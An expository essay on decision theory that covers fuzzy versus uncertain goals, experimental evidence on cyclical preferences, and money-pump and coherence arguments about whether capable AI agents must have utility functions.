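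Armstrong's example is a person who has never thought about population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes that differ in how many people exist and how well they live. Suppose we run a hundred reasonable simulations of how this person might encounter the subject, varying the presentation slightly. In 45 of them the person ends up wanting the greatest total welfare, in 15 the greatest average welfare, and in 40 some compromise. Even though we now know everything about what the person might come to think, we still don't know what the person wants. We could choose total welfare because it was the most common result. We could put the three utility functions on a common scale and average them, either with weights of 45, 15 and 40 or with equal weights. Or we could use a rule that gives extra protection to whichever function does worst. The simulations don't determine which of these methods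 is correct.

An average hides this difference because both cases lead to the same formula. If a machine is uncertain which of several functions u₁, u₂ and so on is the person's real one, and thinks they have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the expected utility of an action is

p₁·EU₁ + p₂·EU₂ + … ,

where EU₁ is the action's expected utility by the first function. If the goal is fuzzy and a designer resolves it by averaging, the score has exactly the same form, with weights that the designer chose in place of the probabilities. Equal numbers give equal scores, so as long as the machine can't learn anything more, it will choose the same actions in both cases.

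The average also depends on the unit of each function, which is arbitrary. Multiplying all the enjoyment scores by 10 doesn't change which options the two functions agree on, but it can change which option has the higher average. With the original scores and equal weights, the legal career A averages 2.5 and the musical career B averages 2. After the multiplication, A averages 11.5 and B averages 15.5. Armstrong therefore puts the functions on a common scale first, but choosing that scale is another decision about the person's goal. Uncertainty requires the same choice, since a probability doesn't determine how large a unit of one function is compared with a unit of another.

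Uncertainty and fuzziness call for different behaviour when the machine can ask a question. With the original scores, suppose that the person cares only about security or only about enjoyment, and the machine gives each a probability of one half. If it acts now, it picks A, with an expected utility of 2.5. If it could first find out which one the person cares about, it would pick A in one case and B in the other, and score 3 either way. Asking is therefore worthwhile as long as it reduces utility by less than 0.5. If the person's goal is fuzzy between security and enjoyment, the averages are the same, but there is no answer to find. A machine that mistakes the fuzziness for uncertainty will keep giving up utility to ask questions that the person can't answer. If it instead treats uncertainty as fuzziness, it will settle on A without asking, even if the person could have said straight away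 that they wanted to play the clarinet.

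## Goals that contradict themselves

Maurice prefers Rome to the mountains, home to Rome, and the mountains to home. No utility function can represent these preferences, because the number it assigned to home would have to be larger than itself. This contradiction depends only on the order of the numbers, so it rules out ordinal functions as well as cardinal ones.

The tools that work for preference gaps fail here too. If Maurice had a set of utility functions, he would prefer one option to another only when at least one function ranked it higher and none ranked it lower. As he went round the cycle from each option to the one he liked less, no function's utility could rise. Each function's utility must also end where it began, so it couldn't fall either, and no function would rank any option in the cycle above another. A threshold fails too, because each preference would require utility to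 fall by more than the threshold, and a number that falls at every step can't return to its starting point.

We could drop one preference and fit a utility function to the other two, but the top choice would then depend on which preference we dropped. Dropping "home over Rome" puts Rome on top, dropping "the mountains over home" puts home on top, and dropping "Rome over the mountains" puts the mountains on top.

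### How a sensible rule can produce a cycle

Maurice has a different reason for each choice, but a single rule can also produce circular choices. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky describes an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience, but knows that intelligence tests are unreliable. The employer therefore picks the candidate with the higher score only if two candidates' scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise picks the more experienced one. Suppose Ann scores 120 and has six years' experience, Ben scores 122 and has four, and Cal scores 124 and has two. The employer picks Ann over Ben and Ben over Cal, because their scores are too close to matter. But Cal's score is 4 points higher than Ann's, so the employer picks Cal over Ann.

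This rule is called a *lexicographic semiorder*. The coffee drinker who couldn't taste half a spoonful of sugar also had a threshold, but had no preference between cups that differed by less than it. The employer decides such cases by comparing experience, which creates the strict preferences that complete the cycle.

A rule can produce a cycle without ignoring any information. Suppose the employer squares any lead in intelligence, so that 2 points count as 4 and 4 points count as 16, and counts each extra year of experience as 3. Ann has 2 more years of experience than Ben but scores 2 points lower, so she beats him by 6 to 4. Ben has the same advantage and disadvantage against Cal, so he also wins by 6 to 4. But Cal scores 4 points higher than Ann and has 4 fewer years of experience, so Cal beats Ann by 16 to 12.

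The cycle arises because the employer compares candidates feature by feature and adds up the advantages. If the employer instead gave each candidate a total score and compared the totals, the score would be a utility function, and no cycle could occur. The two methods always agree if every advantage counts in proportion to its size. Tversky proved that with three or more features, this is the only case in which adding up advantages never produces a cycle. With two features, the condition is slightly weaker. The same curve must convert gaps into advantages for both features, though the features may be measured in different units.

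The method people use may depend on how they receive the information. Tversky suggests that voters are more likely to score candidates separately if each candidate presents all their views in one speech, and to compare them feature by feature if the campaign takes one issue at a time. The same voter's preferences might then fit a utility function in the first campaign and form a cycle in the second.

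### Noise that looks like a cycle

People who face the same choice repeatedly often answer differently, so a cycle in one set of answers may be an accident. *Random-utility models* allow for this by making choices, or the utilities behind them, partly random. In a common version, the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their utilities:

P(A over B) = F(u(A) − u(B)).

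F is a function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 when the utilities are equal. A standard choice is the logistic curve, F(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

Suppose a person's utilities for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. With the logistic curve, the person chooses A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. If we ask about each pair once, the chance of getting A over B, B over C and C over A is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.12, or about 6%. The opposite cycle is equally likely, so this person will give cyclical answers about one time in eight despite having a utility function.

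Asking the same questions many times helps distinguish a true cycle from random error. If choice probabilities depend on utility differences in this way, they satisfy *weak stochastic transitivity*, which means that a person who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also chooses A over C at least half the time. A person with a true cycle and occasional lapses would violate this condition, however many times we asked.

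But a person can violate it without ever having a cyclical preference. *Transitivity of Preferences*, by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, describes a student who lets his adviser choose where on campus to meet. She picks the alumni centre (A) over the library (B) two thirds of the time, and picks the library over the coffee shop (C) and the coffee shop over the alumni centre just as often. She always picks the place closest to where she has been teaching, which gives the order ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays. Her ranking is transitive every day, and the cycle appears only when the student adds up the days.

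A different test allows for shifting rankings. If someone ranks A above B on 90% of days and B above C on 90% of days, the two must coincide on at least 80% of days, and on those days A also ranks above C. In general,

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

This is called a *triangle inequality*. The adviser just satisfies it, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A second adviser chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. The sum is now 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, so no mixture of transitive rankings could produce these choices, even though they look more orderly than the first adviser's and satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

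### Tversky's gambles

Tversky tested whether people could have reliable cycles by offering them five gambles, each of which paid either a prize or nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize. He expected the same people to notice the large difference in chance between a and e and choose the gamble with the better chance.

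Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took part in a preliminary session, and the eight who showed signs of this pattern returned for five weekly sessions. Each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so they wouldn't remember their earlier answers. They played one of their chosen gambles for real money. The first student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but also chose e over a 85% of the time.

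Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, and the violations were significant for five of them in Tversky's statistical test. All the violations were in the predicted direction, whereas random errors should have produced cycles in both directions. In interviews, the students said they were almost certain their preferences were transitive. One described choosing by prize when the gambles were similar and by probability when they were far apart. When asked whether this might lead to intransitivity, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

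In a second experiment, 15 of 36 students passed a similar selection and chose between imaginary college applicants. About 31% of their sets of three choices were cyclical. Tversky estimated that 20% would be cyclical if weak stochastic transitivity held, and 30% if the students were using the threshold rule.

We can't infer from these results how common cycles are, because Tversky selected both the people and the options to produce them. Among 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern in a single session with the original gambles, but only 6 did when the chances of winning were twice as far apart.

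### Were the cycles real?

Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed in 1985 that Tversky had used the wrong reference distribution for his test. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, only one of the violations was significant in the corrected analysis, but more than a hundred later studies cited the experiment as showing failures of transitivity or rational choice. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reports that three of the eight are significant under newer, more accurate methods.

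Regenwetter and colleagues also object that even a real violation of weak stochastic transitivity could come from shifting rankings, like the adviser's. Another problem is that students had to choose between two gambles even when they were indifferent, and when people choose at close to 50–50, small samples easily produce majority cycles by chance. The researchers applied the triangle inequalities to 107 sets of data from earlier studies. Only 12 violated them, four significantly, which is about as many significant violations as chance would produce. But the choices were pooled across many people, so a few people with real cycles could go unnoticed. The researchers also put little weight on this result because some of the choices may not have been independent.

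The evidence from individuals is more favourable to Tversky. Ranyard and colleagues cite a 2014 analysis by Daniel Cavagnaro and Clintin Davis-Stober, who found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for six of Tversky's eight students and against the triangle inequalities for three, so shifting rankings don't easily explain the choices of those three students. Ranyard and colleagues also reanalysed Tversky's data together with four replications. For two thirds of the participants about whom their models made predictions, the best-fitting model violated weak stochastic transitivity.

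Tversky may still have been wrong about the rule people use. Ranyard and colleagues found that adding up advantages explained the choices of about a fifth of all participants significantly better than a threshold did. Birnbaum (2010) reports that few people make risky choices that fit any lexicographic semiorder.

Other gambles produce cycles for a different reason. Suppose lottery A pays $2, $4 or $9, lottery B pays $1, $6 or $8, and lottery C pays $3, $5 or $7, with each prize equally likely. If we draw from two lotteries at once, A beats B in five of the nine possible combinations, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five. All three have an average prize of $5, so someone who cares only about the average is indifferent, but someone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*,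 designed lotteries around this kind of paradox. They found that cycles could be the most common pattern of preference, even after allowing for explanations that combine transitive preferences with random variation.

Some people do seem to have truly cyclical preferences when they face options designed to produce them, but the evidence that human preferences are generally cyclical is poor.

### Groups of utility functions

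The adviser used her three rankings one at a time. If a committee had three members with those rankings, and they voted on every pair, they would have a true cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox of majority voting in 1785. We can give each member a utility function:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second member | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Third member | 1 | 0 | 2 |

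The first and third members of a three-person committee prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. The committee therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one.

A theorem of Hara and colleagues covers preferences like the committee's. It applies to any preference relation over lotteries that satisfies independence and is *reflexive*, meaning that every lottery is at least as good as itself. The relation need not be complete, transitive or continuous. The theorem says that a relation meets these two conditions if and only if there is a collection of groups of utility functions such that

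L is at least as good as M exactly when every group contains a function u with EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

L counts as at least as good as M unless every function in some group ranks M higher.

To represent the committee, we make every pair of members a group. A is at least as good as B, because only the second member disagrees and every group contains someone else. But B is not at least as good as A, because the group made up of the first and third members vetoes it. A is therefore strictly better than B. In general, every pair contains a function in favour of L exactly when at most one of the three is against it, so the groups reproduce majority rule, along with its cycle. (Strictly speaking, each group must also contain all weighted averages of its members. This changes nothing, because an average can favour L only if at least one of the functions in it does.)

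The groups also predict choices between new lotteries. A lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B has expected utilities of 1.6, 0.8 and 0.6 for the three members, and C has utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Two members prefer C, so the committee does too. If the lottery instead has a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of B, the second member's expected utility for it rises to 1.2, and the committee prefers the lottery to C.

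Each of the other axioms of expected utility restricts the groups. The following restrictions hold when there are finitely many outcomes, and in some more general cases.

| Condition on the preferences | Restriction on the groups |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two groups share a function |
| Continuity | The groups and the collection of groups are compact, a technical condition that the committee's groups meet |
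| Continuity and transitivity | Each group contains just one function |
| Completeness, continuity and no strict cycles | All the groups share a function |
| Completeness, continuity and transitive strict preference | There is only one group |
| Completeness, continuity and transitivity | There is one group, containing one function |

The third row is the multi-utility theorem, which requires all the functions to agree, and the last is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Hara and colleagues couldn't find a usable restriction for transitivity alone. If preferences are complete and transitive but not continuous, an older theorem by Melvin Hausner and James Wendel represents them with a ranked series of functions, in which later functions break ties left by earlier ones.

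The committee's preferences are complete because any two pairs of members have someone in common. A cycle is possible because no member belongs to all three pairs. When preferences are complete, L is strictly better than M only if some group unanimously ranks it higher. If all the groups share a function, that function must also rank L higher, so strict preferences can't form a cycle. A system with a shared function therefore always has a best option in any finite set, because no option is strictly better than the one the function ranks highest. But the function doesn't reproduce all the system's preferences, since it may rank one option above another that the system ranks equally.

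These intermediate cases help to explain *preference reversal*, which Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein demonstrated in 1968. Many people prefer a good chance of a small prize to a small chance of a large one, but ask for more money to sell the second gamble. Hara and colleagues prove that preferences can produce this pattern even if they are complete and continuous, satisfy independence and contain no strict cycles. Such preferences can't produce it if strict preference is also transitive. A reversal therefore doesn't prove that a person's preferences contain a strict cycle.

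The theorem doesn't cover every cycle, because some rules that produce cycles also violate independence. Suppose someone ignores differences of up to 2/24 in the chance of winning. They choose Tversky's gamble e over gamble a, because the chances differ by 4/24. If a coin toss first decides whether they get to play at all, the overall chances differ by only 2/24, so they choose a for its larger prize. This violates independence, which requires the same choice in both cases.

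As with the multi-utility theorem, when the representation describes a single person, it means only that the person chooses as if they used these groups of functions. It more plausibly describes how the choice is actually made when, as Hara and colleagues put it, "the decision-maker is made up of distinct individuals", because the functions can then belong to real people and the groups can reflect the voting rule.

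### How far from a utility function?

If someone's preferences form a cycle, no utility function fits them perfectly, but one may still fit well. To measure the fit, we need to know how strongly the person prefers one option to the other in each pair. In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) start with a numerical margin for each pair, such as an average difference in ratings. They then find the utilities whose differences match these margins with the smallest sum of squared errors.

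Suppose someone prefers A to B by 4, B to C by 4 and C to A by 1. If these margins were differences in utility, they would add up to zero around the loop, because it starts and ends at the same option. Instead, they add up to 9. The *combinatorial Hodge decomposition* splits the margins into a part that comes from utilities and a part that circulates around the loop. With three options, the circulating part is the same for every pair, so here it is 9/3 = 3.

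| Pair | Margin | Part from utilities | Circulating part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| B over C | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| C over A | 1 | −2 | 3 |

The best-fitting utilities are therefore 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. The squared margins add up to 16 + 16 + 1 = 33. The squared differences between the utilities add up to 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, or 18% of that total, and the remaining 82% comes from the cycle.

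Suppose the person instead prefers A to C by 5. The loop adds up to 4 + 4 − 5 = 3, so the circulating part is 1. The best utilities are 3, 0 and −3, and they account for 54 of the 57 units of squared margin, or 95%. This person's preferences contain no cycle, because they rank A first, B second and C third. The fit is below 100% only because the margin between A and C is 5 rather than 8, the sum of the other two margins.

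With more options, the decomposition also shows where the conflict lies. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets who disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and about how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer anything in the second set to anything in the first. Most of the circulation is within small loops of similar foods, so the ranking of the second set above the first is reliable even though the rankings within each set aren't. If some pairs have never been compared, circulation can also occur around longer loops that contain no cyclical triangle.

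The decomposition doesn't show what caused the circulation. The student's adviser chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each at odds of two to one. We can use the logarithm of the odds as the margin, which recovers utility differences exactly when choices follow the logistic model. All three margins are then the same, so the best-fitting utilities are equal and explain none of the margins, even though she chose from a clear ranking every day.

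### Consistency under a budget

Economists often know only what people bought and at what prices. Suppose that one week apples cost $2 and pears cost $1, and a shopper spends $20 on 8 apples and 4 pears. The next week the prices are swapped, and the shopper spends $20 on 4 apples and 8 pears. Each week, the shopper could have bought the other week's basket for $16. The first week's purchase therefore suggests that the shopper prefers the first basket to the second, and the second week's purchase suggests the reverse.

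The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases fits some utility function in which more is better if and only if it contains no loop of this kind, of any length. In such a loop, each basket was affordable when the shopper bought the one before it, and at least one cost strictly less than the basket bought. He later proposed an index of how nearly people meet this condition. It treats a purchase as evidence only against baskets that cost no more than a fraction e of what the shopper spent, rather than against every basket they could afford. The index is the largest e at which no contradiction remains. For the shopper it is 16/20, or 0.8, so we would have to shrink the budgets by a fifth to remove the conflict. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1.

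Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, applied the index to 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 decisions about dividing points between two accounts, at an exchange rate that varied between decisions. The computer then picked one decision at random and one of its two accounts with equal probability. The person received €0.25 for every point in that account.

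The average score was 0.881, so the researchers would have had to shrink the budgets by about 12% to remove a typical person's contradictions. In an earlier laboratory experiment with 93 students and staff at Berkeley, the average was 0.954, even though participants made 50 decisions and so had more chances to contradict themselves. In the Dutch sample, older people scored about 5 percentage points lower than younger ones, and people with low incomes about 3 points lower than those with high incomes. Choi and colleagues also found that people who scored one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth. This suggests that the index measures something that matters outside the experiment, although the correlation doesn't show that consistency made anyone richer.

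A high score doesn't mean the fitted function is sensible. Someone who puts every point in the first account scores a perfect 1, as if they cared only about that account, although the second is equally likely to pay and often offers more points. To detect such cases, the researchers added a copy of each decision with the two accounts swapped. The swap shouldn't matter to someone who cares only about money, but the average score fell to 0.733. The researchers also point out that people may be consistent because they follow a simple rule to avoid a difficult calculation, in which case their choices may not reveal their true preferences.

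### What the best-fitting function means

In the example with margins of 4, 4 and 1, the best utilities put A first and C last, although the person prefers C to A. If the conflict comes from noise, the function may be a better guide than the person's one answer about A and C, and asking again should reduce the circulating part. If the person's ranking shifts, a separate function for each situation would work better, as the student could predict his adviser's choice by asking where she had been teaching. If the cycle is real, asking again will confirm it, and the function contradicts something the person wants.

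A poor fit also makes the result depend on which questions we asked. If we hadn't asked about A and C, the utilities 4, 0 and −4 would fit the remaining two margins perfectly, hiding the conflict, and A would come first. Leaving out the question about A and B instead would put B first, and leaving out the one about B and C would put C first, again with a perfect fit each time. In the other example, where the person prefers A to C by 5, the order is A, B, C whichever question we leave out. A function that explains 95% of the squared margins is therefore much safer to use with incomplete data than one that explains 18%.

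There may be no single best function. For the employer who squares differences in intelligence, Ann beats Ben by 2, Ben beats Cal by 2, and Cal beats Ann by 4. The least-squares utilities are −2/3 for Ann, 0 for Ben and 2/3 for Cal, which explain only 11% of the squared margins. They rank Cal first and Ann last, which contradicts two of the employer's three preferences. Three other orders contradict only one preference each: Ann, Ben, Cal; Ben, Cal, Ann; and Cal, Ann, Ben. Someone who wants to reverse as few preferences as possible will therefore choose a different function from someone who wants to stay close to the margins, and will still have three orders to choose from.

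Choi and colleagues hold that if no utility function fits a person's choices, those choices can't be considered purposeful. On this view, choices that don't fit the function are errors, and the function describes what the person was trying to do. That seems right for the shopper, if the purchases were slips they would want to correct. It is less clear for someone who endorses the rule that produced their cyclical choices. When Tversky explained the threshold rule to a student who had made cyclical choices, the student called it "a reasonable way to make choices."

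Jiang and colleagues also warn that cycles may be inherent in the data rather than errors, as when a committee votes. If all three of the employer's candidates apply at once, each loses to one of the others. The least-squares function ranks Cal first, but reversing any one of the three preferences also removes the cycle, and each reversal puts a different candidate first. The employer's rule compares only two candidates at a time, so it doesn't determine whom to hire either.

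## Whether exploitation forces goals into a utility function

Someone who knows that Maurice's preferences form a cycle can use them to take his money. Suppose he has a ticket to the mountains and will pay $10 for any change he prefers. A travel agent charges him $10 to swap it for a ticket to Rome, $10 to cancel Rome and stay at home, and $10 for a ticket to the mountains. Maurice wanted each change, but he ends up with the ticket he started with and $30 less. Philosophers call a series of trades like this a *money pump*.

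AI safety researchers have used money pumps to argue that capable systems will end up with utility functions whether or not anyone gives them one. The argument depends on the idea of a *dominated* plan, which is a plan that is worse than some other available plan in at least one respect the system cares about, and better in none. The *coherence argument* then runs:

1. A system that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow dominated plans.
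2. Sufficiently capable systems don't follow dominated plans.
3. So we can represent sufficiently capable systems as maximising expected utility.

If this is right, gaps and cycles are defects that a system loses as it becomes more capable. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) assumes that AI agents maximise expected utility. He mentions this argument, which he credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, as a possible reason for the assumption, but he calls the assumption substantive and is sceptical of the argument.

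### Pumping a cycle

The travel agent's profit depends on how much Maurice will pay for each change. Suppose the margins of 4, 4 and 1 in the earlier example of a cycle are the most, in dollars, that the person would pay for each change. One trip round the cycle can then cost the person up to $9.

A money pump can work even on someone who ranks the options consistently. Another person in that example prefers A to B by $4, B to C by $4, and A to C by only $5. Starting with C, this person will pay $4 for B and another $4 for A, then accept $5 to go back to C, for a loss of $3. The cycle is among combinations of these options with amounts of money.

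Maurice may be able to protect himself by *backward induction*, which means working back from the last choice. Suppose he knows that the travel agent will make up to three offers, stopping if he refuses one. If he reaches the third offer, he will pay to go to the mountains. So if he accepts the second, he will end up with the mountains and $30 less, and he would rather have Rome and $10 less. He therefore accepts the first offer, refuses the second and goes to Rome.

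A different series of offers costs Maurice money even if he thinks ahead. He is at home, and the agent first offers to leave him alone for $10. If he declines, he can have a free ticket to Rome. If he declines that too, he must choose between staying at home and a free ticket to the mountains. He would choose the mountains at that last step. Declining Rome therefore means going to the mountains, so he would take Rome. Declining the first offer therefore means going to Rome, and he would rather pay $10 to stay at home. He pays, although he could have stayed at home for nothing by turning down every offer.

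This pump is *forcing* because Maurice's preferences determine his choice at each step. He can escape only by resolving beforehand to stay at home at the last step, even though he will prefer the mountains at that point.

### Pumping a gap

The person choosing between law and music prefers A, the legal career, to its worse version, A-minus, but can't rank either against B, the musical career. In 1997, Ruth Chang suggested a pump for such preferences. A recruiter offers to replace A with B, and then B with A-minus. The person has no preference against either trade, so they may accept both and end up with A-minus when they could have kept A.

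But the person can refuse either trade without acting against a preference, so this pump is *non-forcing*. In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a rule that makes a loss impossible, which is to never choose an option worse than one you have already turned down. Under this rule, someone who gave up A for B keeps B when the recruiter offers A-minus.

Thornley shows that following this rule never requires the person to act against a preference, provided that their strict preferences are transitive, they know which offers are coming, and they can use backward induction. Suppose they turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z, and the rule excludes Y because it is worse than X. The rule would conflict with their preferences only if they preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, so every result of turning down X would have been worse than X.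 Someone who foresaw this would have kept X.

The same rule could save Maurice from the second pump. Having turned down Rome, he couldn't go to the mountains, because he likes them less than Rome. But he would then have to stay at home, although he prefers the mountains. So the rule lets someone with a gap in their preferences avoid losses without overriding any of them, while someone with a cycle has to override at least one.

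### What the theorems assume

Supporters of the coherence argument often say that theorems prove its first premise. Thornley replies that no theorem does. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage derive a utility function from axioms about preferences, and neither involves losses. A money pump can connect an axiom with losses, but only given an assumption about how people choose when they face a series of offers.

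Other theorems do concern losses. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose someone thinks that rain is 60% likely and that no rain is also 60% likely. They will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay, so they will lose 20 cents. A theorem shows that people are open to losses of this kind if and only if their degrees of belief violate the laws of probability. But this restricts people's beliefs, not their preferences, so someone who obeys those laws may still be unable to rank law against music.

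The *complete class theorem*, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, comes closest to what the argument needs. Suppose a farmer must choose a crop before knowing whether the summer will be wet or dry, and the harvests have these utilities:

| Crop | Wet summer | Dry summer |
|---|---|---|
| Rice | 10 | 0 |
| Millet | 0 | 10 |
| Beans | 4 | 4 |

Neither rice nor millet is better than beans in both kinds of summer. But tossing a coin to choose between rice and millet has an expected utility of 5 in either kind, so it dominates beans. Beans are also not the best choice at any probability of a wet summer, because the crop suited to the likelier weather always has an expected utility of at least 5. If beans had a utility of 6 instead of 4, nothing would dominate them, and they would be the best choice for a farmer who thought a wet summer between 40% and 60% likely.

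The theorem generalises this correspondence. A policy for choosing actions is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some set of positive probabilities over the possible circumstances. A farmer who avoids dominated policies will therefore act as if they had probabilities for the weather. But we supplied the utilities ourselves before applying the theorem. If the farmer can't rank a good rice harvest against a good millet harvest, we have no numbers to put in the table and can't apply the theorem.

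People whose choices violate the independence axiom also seem open to exploitation. In Allais's example, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble on $2,500, but prefer the gamble when 66 of the 100 tickets pay nothing either way. Suppose a switch determines which of the two they will get if their ticket isn't one of the 66. Before the draw, they pay a penny to set the switch to the gamble. If they then learn that their ticket isn't one of the 66, they pay another penny to set it back to $2,400. In the discussion of *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, one contributor objects that this is a sure loss only if everyone agrees on the probabilities, since someone who thinks that moving the switch changes the odds may have good reason to pay. The contributor compares such schemes to the trades of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in the 1990s. Those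 trades were safe only if the fund's statistical models were right. Another contributor replies that we can use fair coins, whose probabilities nobody disputes, and measure a person's other probabilities by comparison with them.

In 2022, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. But his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume that preferences are complete. If people can avoid losses while their preferences remain incomplete, those three arguments don't apply to them without modification.

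### Objections to Thornley

Yudkowsky replied that he could supply the missing part of the complete class theorem. If someone's preferences form a cycle, he would charge them a penny for each trade around it. If they can't compare two goods, he would swap the goods in whichever direction helps him complete a cycle, and someone with no preference shouldn't object. Thornley answered that the first scheme rules out only cycles, whereas a utility function requires transitivity, and that his own rule protects people from the second scheme. Another participant pointed out that someone who is indifferent between two goods won't object to a swap, but someone who can't compare them may.

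Yudkowsky also asked for a concrete case of a system that lacks a utility function but isn't dominated. Otherwise, he said, Thornley might as well point to a rock, which never follows a dominated plan because it has no preferences. Another participant described an agent that prefers one basket to another if it contains more apples and no fewer bananas, or more bananas and no fewer apples. It leaves other pairs of baskets unranked and follows Thornley's rule. Unlike a rock, this agent will work to get more fruit. It needn't refuse free money either, because it can prefer a banana and $10,000 to an apple even if it can't compare an apple with a banana.

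Preferences that are intransitive as well as incomplete are more troublesome. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z but has a preferential gap between X and Z. We offer it X or Z. If it takes Z, it can then pay a penny for Y and another penny for X. An agent that thinks ahead sees that Z leads to X at a cost of two cents, so it takes X immediately, even if we charge a penny for it. But if X and Z were both free and no further offers followed, it would sometimes take Z. So it will pay to avoid Z only because Z comes with extra options. Thornley agreed that this looks irrational, although the agent never follows a dominated plan.

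He also became less confident in assuming that advanced AI systems will know which offers are coming. Without that knowledge, an agent with these preferences could take Z and then pay two cents for the X it could have had for free. This gives some reason to expect a system that often gets unexpected offers to have transitive preferences, but not to expect its preferences to be complete.

### A committee with vetoes

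In 2019, John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, suggested thinking of a system with gaps in its preferences as a committee. Each member has a utility function and can veto any change that would make them worse off. If a committee has two members, one who cares about security and one who cares about enjoyment, it will replace A-minus with A, but one member will veto any trade between B and either legal career.

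The members' utility functions work like the set of functions in the multi-utility theorem, which also requires unanimity. Wentworth adds the rule that when members disagree, the committee keeps what it has. This stops the recruiter's pump at the first trade. It also makes the committee's choices depend on its past, because the career it ends up with depends on which one it was offered first. Wentworth showed that when there are finitely many options, a finite committee can represent any preferences that contain no cycles.

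Wentworth's main example was a financial market. Traders don't give away wealth, so each has a veto over trades involving their own holdings. What the market will buy or sell depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders, which depends on earlier trades. He concluded that a market in general has no utility function, even though nobody can reliably extract money from it.

### Trading the gaps away

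Wentworth later changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that the members of such a committee can do better by giving up some of their vetoes. In its example, Wentworth and David Lorell share a pizza and rate the toppings as follows.

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

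John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with each, so the three toppings have the same pattern as A, A-minus and B. John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. They might both gain if each gave up his veto.

Whether they gain depends on how often each offer comes. Suppose that on 20 evenings they have mushroom and can trade it for anchovy, and on 60 evenings they have anchovy and can trade it for pepperoni. If they refuse every trade, David's total utility is 200 and John's is 100. If they accept every trade, John's total rises to 200 but David's falls to 180, so David wouldn't sign.

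Wentworth and Lorell solve this problem with a random draw. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with a probability of one third. On average, the pair now eat anchovy on 60 evenings, as before, and pepperoni on the 20 evenings when they would have had mushroom. David's expected total rises by 20 to 220, and John's rises by 20 to 120.

After the draw, the committee's preferences fit an ordinal utility function. If David has given up his veto, the order is sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. If he hasn't, anchovy and pepperoni remain unranked, but both are now above mushroom, so giving them the same number does no harm. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a similar contract is available whenever a system prefers one option to another and can't rank either against a third. They conclude that a system that leaves such options unranked passes up gains, so avoiding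 dominated plans implies maximising utility.

They list several weaknesses in the argument. The members think about the future when they sign the contract but ignore it when they trade. If the members planned ahead when trading, they might accept mushroom because they expected to exchange it for sausage, so the value of mushroom would depend on the time left and on what they had learned about future offers. The members might also disagree about which offers were likely, and then there might be no probability that suited them both.

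### Planning with gaps

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen replies that the committee loses out because of how it chooses, and that it could avoid the loss without filling the gaps in its preferences. Petersen calls a system *unexploitable* if no forcing pump works on it, *opportunistic* if it never happens to accept a sure loss or miss a sure gain, and *invulnerable* if it is both.

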